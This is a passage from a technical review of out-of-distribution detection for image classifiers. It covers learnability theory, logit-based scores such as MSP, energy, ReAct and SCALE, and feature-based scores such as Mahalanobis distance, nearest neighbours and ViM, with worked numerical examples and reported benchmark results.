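The hypothesis's most important prediction for near-OOD images is that detection will fail when a novel object has familiar features. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap". They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 745 species of bird or 1,501 species of insect, so that the networks could not have seen the novel species in pretraining. When the largest logit was used to detect novel species closely related to a known one, typically in the same genus, the AUROC was 68% for birds and 75% for insects.

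Detection generally improved as the novel species became more distantly related to the training species, but it got worse again for the most distant group, plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants were familiar because they often appeared in the background of the training photographs. If so, detection depends on how many learned features a picture activates, which biological distance predicts only roughly.

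### Why calibration does not help

Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, divides every logit by a constant $T$. Engineers choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images of known classes. For logits of 6, 1 and 0, setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 99% to 88%. But if images of a jellyfish and the photosphere both produce those logits, both get 88%, and no other value of $T$ would separate them. A fixed $T$ also doesn't prevent the extreme confidence that Hein and colleagues proved can occur, because the gap between logits grows without limit.

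More flexible calibration methods have the same problem if they use only images from known classes, because those images contain no evidence about how confident the classifier should be on images from other classes.

Good calibration can require low confidence on known objects. If a photograph could equally well show a Norwich or a Norfolk terrier, a well-calibrated classifier should give each about 50%. Basart notes that ImageNet has several groups of similar classes, so a detector based on confidence will often wrongly reject known objects.

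Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers were much less certain about photographs containing several known objects than about other known images. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was about 60%. The classifiers' uncertainty about which known label to choose was reasonable, but a detector has to determine whether any known label applies.

Another approach estimates how uncertain the network's parameters are, given limited training data. Li and colleagues tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images of these three classes, uncertainty about the parameters fell and out-of-distribution detection got worse. The extra images reduced uncertainty about how to separate the three classes, but not about what might lie outside them.

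### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could overcome this lack of information, given enough images of known classes. In their framework, the algorithm receives $n$ labelled examples of known classes and none of novel ones. It produces a rule $h$ that either gives an image a known label or rejects it. If a share $\alpha$ of the test images are novel, the rule's risk is

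$$R_\alpha(h) = (1 - \alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is its expected error on known images and $R_{\text{out}}$ its expected error on novel ones. The algorithm doesn't know $\alpha$ or the distribution of novel images, so the theory considers a collection of possible situations. Detection is learnable for that collection if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk in every one of them as $n$ grows.

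Fang and colleagues show that this requires the following condition for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1 - \alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value that the available rules can approach. Under this condition, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best performance on known and novel images at the same time.

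Overlap between the two groups can make this impossible. Suppose there is one known class, and 10% of its images are indistinguishable from 10% of the novel ones. Accepting everything gives no errors on known images, and rejecting everything gives none on novel images, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single rule has to either accept or reject the shared images, so if half the test images are novel, it will be wrong on at least 5% of all test images. Whether accepting or rejecting the shared images gives fewer errors depends on $\alpha$, which can't be estimated from the training images.

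If the collection includes every possible pair of known and novel distributions, detection is not learnable with any non-trivial set of rules. Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap between the two distributions, detection is not learnable if three conditions hold: for every image, some available rule rejects it; there is no finite limit on how many images a rule can accept; and the set of rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of images that the rules can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable. Detection is harder because any finite training set leaves gaps, which might contain rarer images of known classes or images of novel classes.

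Fang and colleagues also identify cases where learning is possible:

- There is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough.
- There are finitely many possible known distributions and the inputs are bounded. For each known distribution, one rule must also be nearly optimal on known images and on every novel distribution that might accompany it.
- The data have a density that stays within fixed limits, some available rule makes no errors, and the set of rules is not too complex.

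A guarantee that requires finitely many possible inputs is of little practical use for digital photographs. The number of possible images is finite but enormous, because a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, usually with 256 possible levels each.

The theoretical results are more encouraging for far-OOD images, where detection is learnable with suitable rules if known and novel images are always more than some fixed distance $\tau$ apart. In some near-OOD tasks, known and novel images may overlap, and those tasks may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues leave a full theory of near-OOD detection as an open question. A later version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapts the theory to commonly used evaluation measures and again proves several impossibility theorems.

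Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition. Uniform learnability means that one limit on the number of training images works for every situation in the collection. Non-uniform learnability allows the necessary number to depend on the situation. They found that the absence of overlap is insufficient even under the weaker definition, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Further assumptions can make detection learnable:

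| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Groups more than $\tau$ apart | Yes | If the known region has limited size |
| No overlap, and one group has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | If the known region has limited size |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
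| No overlap, convex known region, and known data with a density | Yes | No |

When known and novel images are more than $\tau$ apart, Garov and Chaudhuri's method amounts to accepting any image within $\tau$ of a training image, so it never accepts a novel one. It rejects many known images when the training set is small, but fewer as the training set fills the known region. But the number of images needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with its dimension, which makes the method impractical for raw pixels.

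Garov and Chaudhuri cite ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of geometrically separated data. This may be true in the narrow sense that no photograph appears in both. But the guarantee is useful only if almost every known test image is closer to a training image than any ImageNet-O photograph is. This is unlikely to hold for pixel distances, since two photographs of the same kind of object can have very different pixels. It might hold for distances between a network's features, but ImageNet-O consists of photographs whose features led ResNet-50 to a confident known label, so there is little reason to expect a wide gap there.

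## Detection scores computed from the classifier's outputs

Because no algorithm can detect every kind of unfamiliar image, practical detectors rely on regularities in how trained networks respond to images. Some of these regularities appear in the logits, which the classifier computes anyway. MSP, MaxLogit, energy, KL-matching and GEN are different ways to turn the logits into a detection score. ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE first change the features or the last layer's weights, then recompute the logits and usually use their energy as the score.

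### MSP, MaxLogit and energy

Since softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, MSP can be written as

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp(z_j - z_{\max})}$$

The closest rivals matter most, because each term shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. MaxLogit is simply the top logit, $z_{\max}$. The energy score uses every logit:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \ln \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The name comes from physics, where the negative of a similar quantity is called free energy. Some papers negate the score, so unfamiliar images should score higher.

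Four invented pictures and a classifier with three classes show how the scores differ:

| Picture | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear known object | 10, 4, 3 | 0.997 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Unfamiliar object, weak resemblance to one class | 5, −1, −2 | 0.997 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Known object that fits two similar classes | 10, 10, 3 | 0.500 | 10 | 10.7 |
| Unfamiliar object that fits all classes equally | 5, 5, 5 | 0.333 | 5 | 6.1 |

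Maximum softmax probability (MSP) can't separate the clear known object from the weak resemblance, because both have the same gaps between logits. MaxLogit and energy separate them easily. They also give a high score to the known object that fits two classes, such as a terrier that could be either of two breeds, whereas its MSP is only 0.5.

This extra information helps if known images produce larger logits. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that they did on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Its average energy was 17.2 on known images, 11.4 on plant photographs from the website iNaturalist, and 13.1 on NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one for known objects. Replacing MSP with energy lowered FPR95 from 43% to 31% on the plants but raised it from 57% to 61% on NINCO, whose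 energies were closer to those of known images.

Energy can mislead because it also rises when the classifier is unsure. Taking logarithms in the formula for MSP gives

$$S_{\text{energy}} = z_{\max} - \ln S_{\text{MSP}}$$

If two pictures have the same top logit, the one with the lower confidence gets the higher energy. In the table, the object that fits all classes equally scores 6.1, more than the 5.0 for the object that resembles only one. The effect is small with three classes, but with 1,000 the other logits can add as much as 6.9 to the energy. If one logit is 10 and the other 999 are 0, MSP is 96% and energy is 10.0. If all 1,000 logits are 4, MSP is 0.1% but energy is 10.9. MaxLogit avoids this error, but it also leaves out the other logits when they would be informative.

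MaxLogit and energy share another weakness because both depend on the overall level of the logits. Training does not control this level directly, since the loss depends only on the gaps between logits. Any difference in level between known and unfamiliar images is a by-product of training, and it may be large in one network and absent in another.

The choice of measure can also change which score looks better. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Guglielmo and Masana report an AUROC of 90.0% for energy and 89.8% for MSP, but an FPR95 of 48% for energy and only 37% for MSP. FPR95 depends heavily on the 5% of known images with the lowest scores, so a score can rank most pairs of images correctly and still need a threshold that lets many unfamiliar images through.

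### KL-matching and GEN

KL-matching compares an image's probabilities with the typical probabilities for each known class. It requires some known images, from which a researcher computes an average probability vector $d_k$ for each class $k$. The score is

$$S_{\text{KL}}(x) = -\min_k \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{d_{k,i}}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two vectors are identical and grows as they differ.

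Suppose the classifier typically gives Norwich terriers 60% for Norwich terrier, 35% for Norfolk terrier and 5% for teapot. A picture with exactly these probabilities has a divergence of zero, so KL-matching accepts it even though the classifier's confidence is only 60%. A picture that gets 60% for Norwich terrier, 5% for Norfolk terrier and 35% for teapot has a divergence of 0.58 from the typical Norwich terrier. MSP is 60% for both pictures.

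However, a picture that gets 100% for Norwich terrier has a divergence of 0.51, so KL-matching gives an unusually clear example almost as bad a score as the mixture of terrier and teapot. KL-matching also misses confident mistakes. If clear jellyfish typically get 99% for jellyfish, a picture of the photosphere with the same probabilities gets the same score as a typical jellyfish. On Guglielmo and Masana's five sets of unfamiliar images, KL-matching with ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 of 57.0%, almost the same as MSP's 57.1%.

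GEN, short for generalised entropy, measures how far the largest probabilities are from certainty:

$$S_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,(1 - p_{(m)})^{\gamma}$$

Here $p_{(m)}$ is the $m$-th largest probability, $M$ is the number of classes included in the sum, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A small $\gamma$ makes the score sensitive to small probabilities that barely affect MSP. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a picture that gets 99% for one class and 1% for another scores −1.26. If the remaining 1% is split evenly between two classes, the score falls to −1.81, although MSP is still 99%. Limiting the sum to $M$ classes keeps hundreds of negligible probabilities from dominating the result.

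GEN and KL-matching start from softmax probabilities, so neither can distinguish logits of 10, 4 and 3 from logits of 5, −1 and −2. GEN still did better than energy in the same ResNet-50 test, with an average FPR95 of 47.5% compared with 50.5%. MSP therefore discards useful information about how probability is spread over the other classes, as well as the level of the logits.

### Changing the features or weights first

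ReAct limits how large any feature can be by replacing each feature $h_j$ with $\min(h_j, c)$, where $c$ is a high percentile of the feature values that known images produce. The method was motivated by the observation that unfamiliar images often produce a few abnormally large feature values, which lead to overconfident predictions.

For example, suppose a logit is the sum of four features. An image from a known class with features 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a logit of 8, while an image from an unfamiliar class with features 0, 1, 9 and 0 has a logit of 10. Capping each feature at 3 leaves the first logit at 8 but lowers the second to 4.

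DICE changes the weights of the last layer instead. It estimates how much each connection between a feature and a class contributes to the logits of known images, keeps the connections that contribute most, and sets the rest to zero. The reasoning is that the weaker connections add mostly noise, which can raise the logits of unfamiliar images.

ASH simplifies the features of each image by setting all those below a chosen percentile to zero. One version, ASH-P, stops there, and ASH-B replaces the surviving features with their average. ASH-S multiplies the survivors by $e^r$, where

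$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all features}}{\text{sum of the features above the percentile}}$$

SCALE multiplies every feature by $e^r$ and removes none. Suppose that only the largest of four features exceeds the percentile. If the features are 3, 2, 2 and 1, then $r = 8/3$ and the multiplier is about 14. If they are 6, 1, 1 and 0, the total is the same, but $r = 8/6$ and the multiplier is about 4. SCALE thus amplifies features more when activity is spread over many of them than when a few dominate. Multiplying all features by the same number rarely changes the predicted label.

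The paper that introduced SCALE contains a proof that scaling helps detection and that pruning, as in ASH, harms it. The proof assumes that features follow a bell curve with negative values set to zero, and that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for known images than for unfamiliar ones. Guglielmo and Masana checked the ratio in four standard test set-ups and found the opposite in three, where pruning also separated known from unfamiliar images better than scaling did over a wide range of percentiles. The proof may explain SCALE's success in some cases, but it can't explain it in general.

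Whether ReAct's premise holds also depends on the network. Guglielmo and Masana ranked each image's features by size and compared the averages for known and unfamiliar images. Unfamiliar images had larger top features in the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, but smaller ones in the CIFAR-10 network, where ReAct raised FPR95 from 48% to 51%.

An alternative called RAS replaces an image's largest feature with the average largest feature of known images, its second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values, and only their arrangement differs. Raising features that were too small improved detection in most tests, and so did lowering those that were too large. This suggests that abnormally large activations are only part of the problem.

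The following table gives their FPR95 for three networks trained on ImageNet-1K, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 50.5% | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| ReAct | 42.5% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| DICE | 54.1% | 95.3% | 65.2% |
| ASH-S | 35.1% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
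| SCALE | 34.0% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| RAS | 40.9% | 45.3% | 55.2% |

SCALE and ASH-S did best on ResNet-50, but ASH-S was worse than guessing on both other networks. Its AUROC on ConvNeXt-B was 27%, so an unfamiliar image usually scored higher than a known one. The results also favour ReAct, DICE, ASH-S and SCALE, because the researchers tuned each method's settings on a separate set of unfamiliar images. Energy and RAS have no such settings.

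ASH-S and SCALE fail partly because their multiplier assumes that features are never negative. ResNet-50 meets this assumption because its features come out of a ReLU, so $r$ is at least 1. ConvNeXt and vision transformers can have negative features. If the features are 3, −1, −1 and −2 and only the 3 exceeds the percentile, then $r = -1/3$ and the multiplier is 0.72, so a step meant to amplify the features shrinks them. *CORE* (2026) gives a related reason why ASH fails on transformers. ASH assumes that most features are close to zero, but a normalising step in transformers spreads activity more evenly, so pruning removes useful information.

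Another weakness of SCALE is that it uses the same percentile for every image. *AdaSCALE* (2025) raises this objection and adjusts the percentile according to how much an image's largest features shift when its pixels change slightly. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, this lowered average FPR95 to 30% on ResNet-50 and 47% on ConvNeXt-B, but it requires an extra backward pass through the network for each image. There may be no adjustment that suits every case, since *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that the best way to reshape features can vary with the kind of unfamiliar image.

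### Why the training recipe may matter

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the energy score did worse than MSP and MaxLogit on a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K. Averaged over NINCO's 64 classes, FPR95 was 64.7% with MSP, 71.5% with MaxLogit and 89.1% with energy. For a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, it was 47.2% with MSP and 43.3% with energy, so the architecture alone can't explain energy's poor result.

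Results from two ResNet-50s provide further evidence that training matters. Guglielmo and Masana tested ReAct on NINCO with a ResNet-50 that has 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and got an FPR95 of 56%. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy, also trained only on ImageNet-1K, and got 97%. The comparison isn't exact, because Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged over classes and the two teams may have set ReAct's limit differently. But a 41-point gap is hard to explain without a difference in how the networks were trained.

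Label smoothing is one possible cause. In ordinary training, the target is 100% for the correct class, and the loss keeps falling as that class's logit rises further above the others. This encourages large logits on known images. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) cites a team that attributes overconfidence to the growth of logits during training, but the same growth may make energy informative.

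Label smoothing sets the correct class's target probability slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder evenly over all classes. A common setting with 1,000 classes gives about 90% to the correct class and 0.01% to each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds the others by 9.1, and a larger lead increases it. An image from a known class that reaches this minimum has an energy of 9.2 if its other logits are 0. An image with all its logits at 0 has an energy of 6.9. Raising all of that second image's logits by a little more than 2.3 would give it the higher energy, but its MSP would still be 0.1%, compared with 90% for the known image.

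Mixup may have a similar effect. It trains a network on blends of two pictures, with the labels blended in the same proportions. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that this implicitly smooths the labels and makes predictions less certain. ConvNeXt's published recipe for training on ImageNet-1K includes mixup and label smoothing.

The experimental support for this explanation is indirect. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that label smoothing made detection worse at every strength tested, but it used house numbers and small CIFAR pictures as the known images and did not test ConvNeXt. Smoothing also can't be the whole explanation, because the recipe for the ConvNeXt-B first trained on ImageNet-21K includes it too, and energy worked better than MSP for that model. A direct test would train the same network on ImageNet-1K with and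 without each technique, then compare energy with MSP.

### Results on ImageNet-O

Guglielmo and Masana did not test on ImageNet-O. OpenImage-O, one of their five sets, is a separate collection. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) did use ImageNet-O in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but with a different kind of classifier, CLIP. CLIP is trained to match images with text, and it can classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class, with the similarities serving as logits. They used the ViT-B/16 version without further training, and tested it with all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as known and then with only 100.

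They also proposed a new score, LogitGap, which subtracts the average of the next-largest logits from the top one:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} z_{(j)}$$

Here $z_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest logit, and $N$ is a fifth of the number of classes. These are the results on ImageNet-O:

| Score | FPR95, 1,000 classes | AUROC, 1,000 classes | FPR95, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
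| Energy | 81.6% | 75.6% | 54.1% |
| MaxLogit | 77.2% | 77.9% | 48.0% |
| MSP (called MCM when used with CLIP) | 75.9% | 79.5% | 48.6% |
| LogitGap | 72.4% | 81.3% | 43.7% |

Energy did worst in all three columns. Liang, Hou and colleagues observed that unfamiliar images tend to have a lower top logit than known ones but higher logits for the other classes. Those higher logits make an image look more familiar under Energy and less familiar under LogitGap. Like MSP, LogitGap doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. If it averages over all the classes, for example, logits of 10, 4 and 3 score 6.5, and so do logits of 5, −1 and −2. Its advantage over MSP must therefore come from how it weights the other classes. MSP depends mainly on those with the highest logits, while LogitGap gives equal weight to every one it includes.

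The team also proved that LogitGap's FPR95 is never higher than MSP's if softmax first divides the logits by a constant greater than $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes the constant must exceed 1,998, which makes the probabilities almost equal. MSP then ranks images in nearly the same order as LogitGap computed over all classes, so the proof has little relevance to MSP as people normally use it. The measured improvement of 3.5 points is better evidence for LogitGap.

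FPR95 was much lower with 100 known classes, probably in part because many of the classes that ImageNet-O photographs resemble had been removed. The paper also reports an AUPR of 98.7% for energy with 1,000 classes, but chance would be 96.2% if the test used all 50,000 validation images. The figure was computed with ID as the positive class, so it isn't comparable with the AUPR scores in the original ImageNet-O paper.

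For ordinary classifiers, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on ImageNet-O, including MSP, MaxLogit, energy, KL-matching, GEN, ReAct, DICE, ASH-S and SCALE, but published only the best result for each network. With ResNet-50, the lowest FPR95 was 69.2%, so none of these nine scores did better. The lowest was 18.0% with EVA02-L, a much larger transformer also trained on ImageNet-21K. The best score for that network measured distances between features instead of using the logits. Because of ImageNet-O's filter, the ResNet-50 figure may overstate the difficulty for that network.

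## Detection scores computed from internal features

Logits keep only part of the information in a network's features, so a score based on logits can miss what makes an image unfamiliar. Feature-based scores compare an image's features with those of the training images.

A researcher runs the trained network over the training set and stores each image's feature vector. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. For ImageNet-1K, about 1.2 million points show which parts of the space known objects occupy. A new image's detection score depends on how close its vector lies to the stored ones.

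Detection scores computed from internal features rely on unfamiliar images being farther from the training images in feature space than known images are. Li and colleagues found an exception with dogs and cats.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the centre of a class, relative to how much known images vary in that direction. Lee and colleagues proposed it for OOD detection in 2018. It requires the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and a covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around their class averages:

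$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \mu_{y_i})(h_i - \mu_{y_i})^T$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of training image $i$, $y_i$ is its class, and $n$ is the number of training images. The squared distance from a new image to class $c$, and the detection score, are

$$d_c(h) = (h - \mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu_c), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c d_c(h)$$

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the class mean is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. But (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1² = 1 and 4² = 16.

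The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with the same spread (covariance) for every class. If both assumptions hold, a smaller distance means that the class produces such features more often. A shared covariance matrix is also needed in practice, because ImageNet-1K has only about 1,200 training images per class, too few to vary in all 2,048 directions of ResNet-50's feature space. A covariance matrix estimated from a single class would therefore have no inverse.

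Lee and colleagues combined features from several layers, but later work mostly uses only the last features before the logits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested both versions on BiT, a variant of ResNet. Adding features from lower layers reduced average AUROC across four test sets from 87% to 56%.

### Subtracting what all classes share

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that the Mahalanobis distance works well on far-OOD images but often fails on near-OOD ones. To see why, they split the squared distance into separate directions:

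$$d_c(h) = \sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the image's deviation from the class mean in direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of known images in that direction. In a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the novel images, the novel images deviated more than known ones, on average, only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. Deviations in the remaining directions contributed much of the total distance but hardly differed between the two groups.

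Ren and colleagues reproduced the problem with simulated data. They drew points with 1,024 features from two known classes, with means of −1 and +1 on the first feature and 0 on the others, and a standard deviation of 0.25 on every feature within each class. The novel points had means of −3 and +3 on the first feature, eight standard deviations from the nearest known class, which adds about 64 to their squared distance. But the other 1,023 features add an average of 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45. The distance score's AUROC was only 83%, although the first feature alone separates known from novel points perfectly.

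Their solution, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to one normal distribution fitted to all the training features without regard to class:

$$S_{\text{RMaha}}(x) = -\min_c \left[d_c(h) - d_0(h)\right]$$

In the simulation, the overall distribution matches the class distributions on every feature except the first, so the terms for the other features nearly cancel. On the first feature, the overall distribution is much wider than either class. The difference is about 0 for known points and about 56 for novel ones, and AUROC rises to 100%. Detection of near-OOD images should improve because they share most of their properties with known images.

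The same cancellation can hide novelty in a direction that doesn't separate the known classes. If a simulated point were eight standard deviations from the mean on the second feature, both distances would grow by 64 and their difference would not change. Far-OOD images may well be unusual in such directions. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the two distances on 44 ImageNet classifiers. The relative version lowered average FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8% on two near-OOD test sets, but raised it by about one percentage point on three far-OOD sets.

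On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative distance raised AUROC from 75% to 81%, compared with 80% for MSP. The distance to the overall distribution alone gave 53%. Keeping only the 76 directions with the largest variance gave 80%, but Ren and colleagues found the number 76 by trying every possible cut-off on the test itself, whereas the relative distance has no cut-off to choose.

Subtraction helps less if the features already match the task. For a transformer pretrained on other images, subtraction raised AUROC from 67% to 80% on the same test. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94% and the relative distance 93%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that don't help separate the classes.

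Longer training can also make the plain distance worse at detection. In a network that identifies bacteria from DNA sequences, the plain distance's AUROC rose to 66% early in training, then fell to 53% even as the network classified known bacteria more accurately. The relative distance's AUROC rose along with accuracy and finished at 69%.

### Normalising the length of the features

The Mahalanobis distance works much better on some networks than on others, and classification accuracy doesn't predict which. Müller and Hein's main example is SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Its FPR95 on NINCO was 58%, compared with 31% for a ViT-B/16 with 84.5% accuracy.

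Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\lVert h \rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared features. In SwinV2-B, this length varied widely, both within and between classes. It would vary little if the model's 1,024 features followed a normal distribution within each class, because high and low values would largely balance out. The spread of the features also differed from class to class, so the shared covariance matrix fit poorly.

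The ViT nearly met both assumptions. It was trained with augreg, a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Müller and Hein do not explain why augreg produces such regular features.

With SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they showed known objects. Müller and Hein showed this by rescaling the feature vectors of NINCO images while leaving those of known images unchanged. The detector rejected every NINCO image when they doubled the vectors' length and accepted every one when they halved it. It also accepted a vector of all zeros.

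For example, suppose known images vary around their class mean independently in 1,024 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and every class mean is 20 units from zero. A known image's squared distance from its class mean is then about 1,024, because each direction contributes 1 on average. The zero vector's squared distance is 20² = 400, so it looks more familiar than almost any real image.

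This can happen even if the features follow a normal distribution exactly, because the detector never rejects an image for being too close to a mean. Very long feature vectors in the training set can make the problem worse by inflating the covariance matrix, which reduces the zero vector's distance while the average distance for training images stays at 1,024.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances:

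$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Every image then has a feature vector of length 1, so only its direction matters. Normalisation lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58% to 31%, the same as the ViT's without it. Over all 44 networks and five test sets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. With the relative distance, it fell less, from 41.8% to 38.9%, so the relative distance no longer had an advantage on average. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that one of the two normalised distances did best for six of eight networks on a harder near-OOD test, though by small margins.

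Normalisation made detection worse on only three of the 44 networks. Two were ViTs trained with augreg, whose features were already regular. The third was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

Another way to correct the distance is to adjust the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) does this, raising average AUROC on near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18 from 69% to 80%.

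### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

Nearest-neighbour detection makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, normalise the features and measure the ordinary distance to the $k$-th nearest training image:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat{h} - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert$$

For ImageNet-1K, the method uses $k = 1{,}000$, nearly the number of images in one class. A novel image therefore can't pass as familiar just because it resembles one odd or mislabelled training image. The method assumes that the features place similar images close together and that distance matters equally in every direction.

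A statistical test rejected normality for the features of each class, which supported their decision not to assume a normal distribution. They also proved that a threshold on this distance matches the best possible decision based on an estimate of how densely known images fill each region. The proof assumes that novel images are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions. Near-OOD classes fit this assumption poorly because they tend to cluster close to known ones.

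Normalisation is essential here too, because differences in length can otherwise outweigh differences in direction. Two feature vectors of lengths 30 and 10 that point in the same direction are 20 units apart, while two of length 1 at right angles are 1.4 apart. Without normalisation, average FPR95 was 61 points higher for a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

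Searching a small sample of the more than one million stored vectors takes less computation and works about as well as searching them all. With an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1% of the training images and $k = 10$ gave an average FPR95 of 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set. Results varied widely by kind of image. With the full set, FPR95 was 11% on textures and 78% on photographs of places.

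Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours did much better than the Mahalanobis distance, which had an FPR95 of 87% on the same ResNet-50. In Müller and Hein's larger comparison, the plain Mahalanobis distance did better, averaging 42.5% against 48.9% for nearest neighbours. The choice of network probably explains much of the disagreement. On a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, Müller and Hein also found that nearest neighbours did better, with 47.0% against 95.5%. Normalising the features, as Mahalanobis++ does, was enough to remove that advantage, bringing the Mahalanobis figure down to 44.5%.

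Cosine similarity needs only one stored vector per class. It measures the angle between an image's features and each class mean:

$$S_{\text{cos}}(x) = \max_c \frac{h \cdot \mu_c}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert \mu_c \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so this score and the nearest-neighbour score use the same notion of closeness. But this score also represents each class by a single mean. If a class contains objects photographed in two very different ways, its mean may lie between them and resemble neither.

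Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a relative version, which applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest probability. Like MSP, it gives a low score to an image that resembles two classes equally, even if it resembles both strongly.

Müller and Hein report that Mahalanobis++ did better than cosine similarity and nearest neighbours in every case they considered. None of the three methods uses the length of the feature vector, so this suggests that knowing how much the features of known images vary in each direction is useful.

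### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It finds the directions in which training features vary most, which form the principal subspace, and splits each image's features into a part inside this subspace and a residual $r$ outside it. For features with more than 1,500 dimensions, Wang and colleagues keep 1,000 directions, so ResNet-50's residual has 1,048 dimensions. They also shift the origin of the feature space so that the last layer's constants disappear from the calculation.

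The length of the residual becomes an extra logit:

$$z_0 = \alpha \lVert r \rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average largest logit on training images}}{\text{average } \lVert r \rVert \text{ on training images}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ gives the extra logit the same average size as the largest ordinary one. Softmax over all 1,001 logits then gives a probability for the extra class, and a high probability marks the image as unfamiliar. ViM thus adds a class for everything outside the original 1,000 without needing examples of unfamiliar images. An equivalent detection score is

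$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{1{,}000} \exp(z_j) - \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

This is the energy score minus the extra logit.

Suppose the largest logit averages 10 on training images and the residual averages 4, so $\alpha = 2.5$. With three classes, an image with logits of 10, 4 and 3 and a residual of 4 has an energy of 10.0 and an extra logit of 10, so it scores about 0. A second image with the same logits gets the same MSP, MaxLogit and energy scores, but its residual is 6, so its extra logit is 15 and it scores about −5. Its probability for the extra class is 99%, compared with 50% for the first image.

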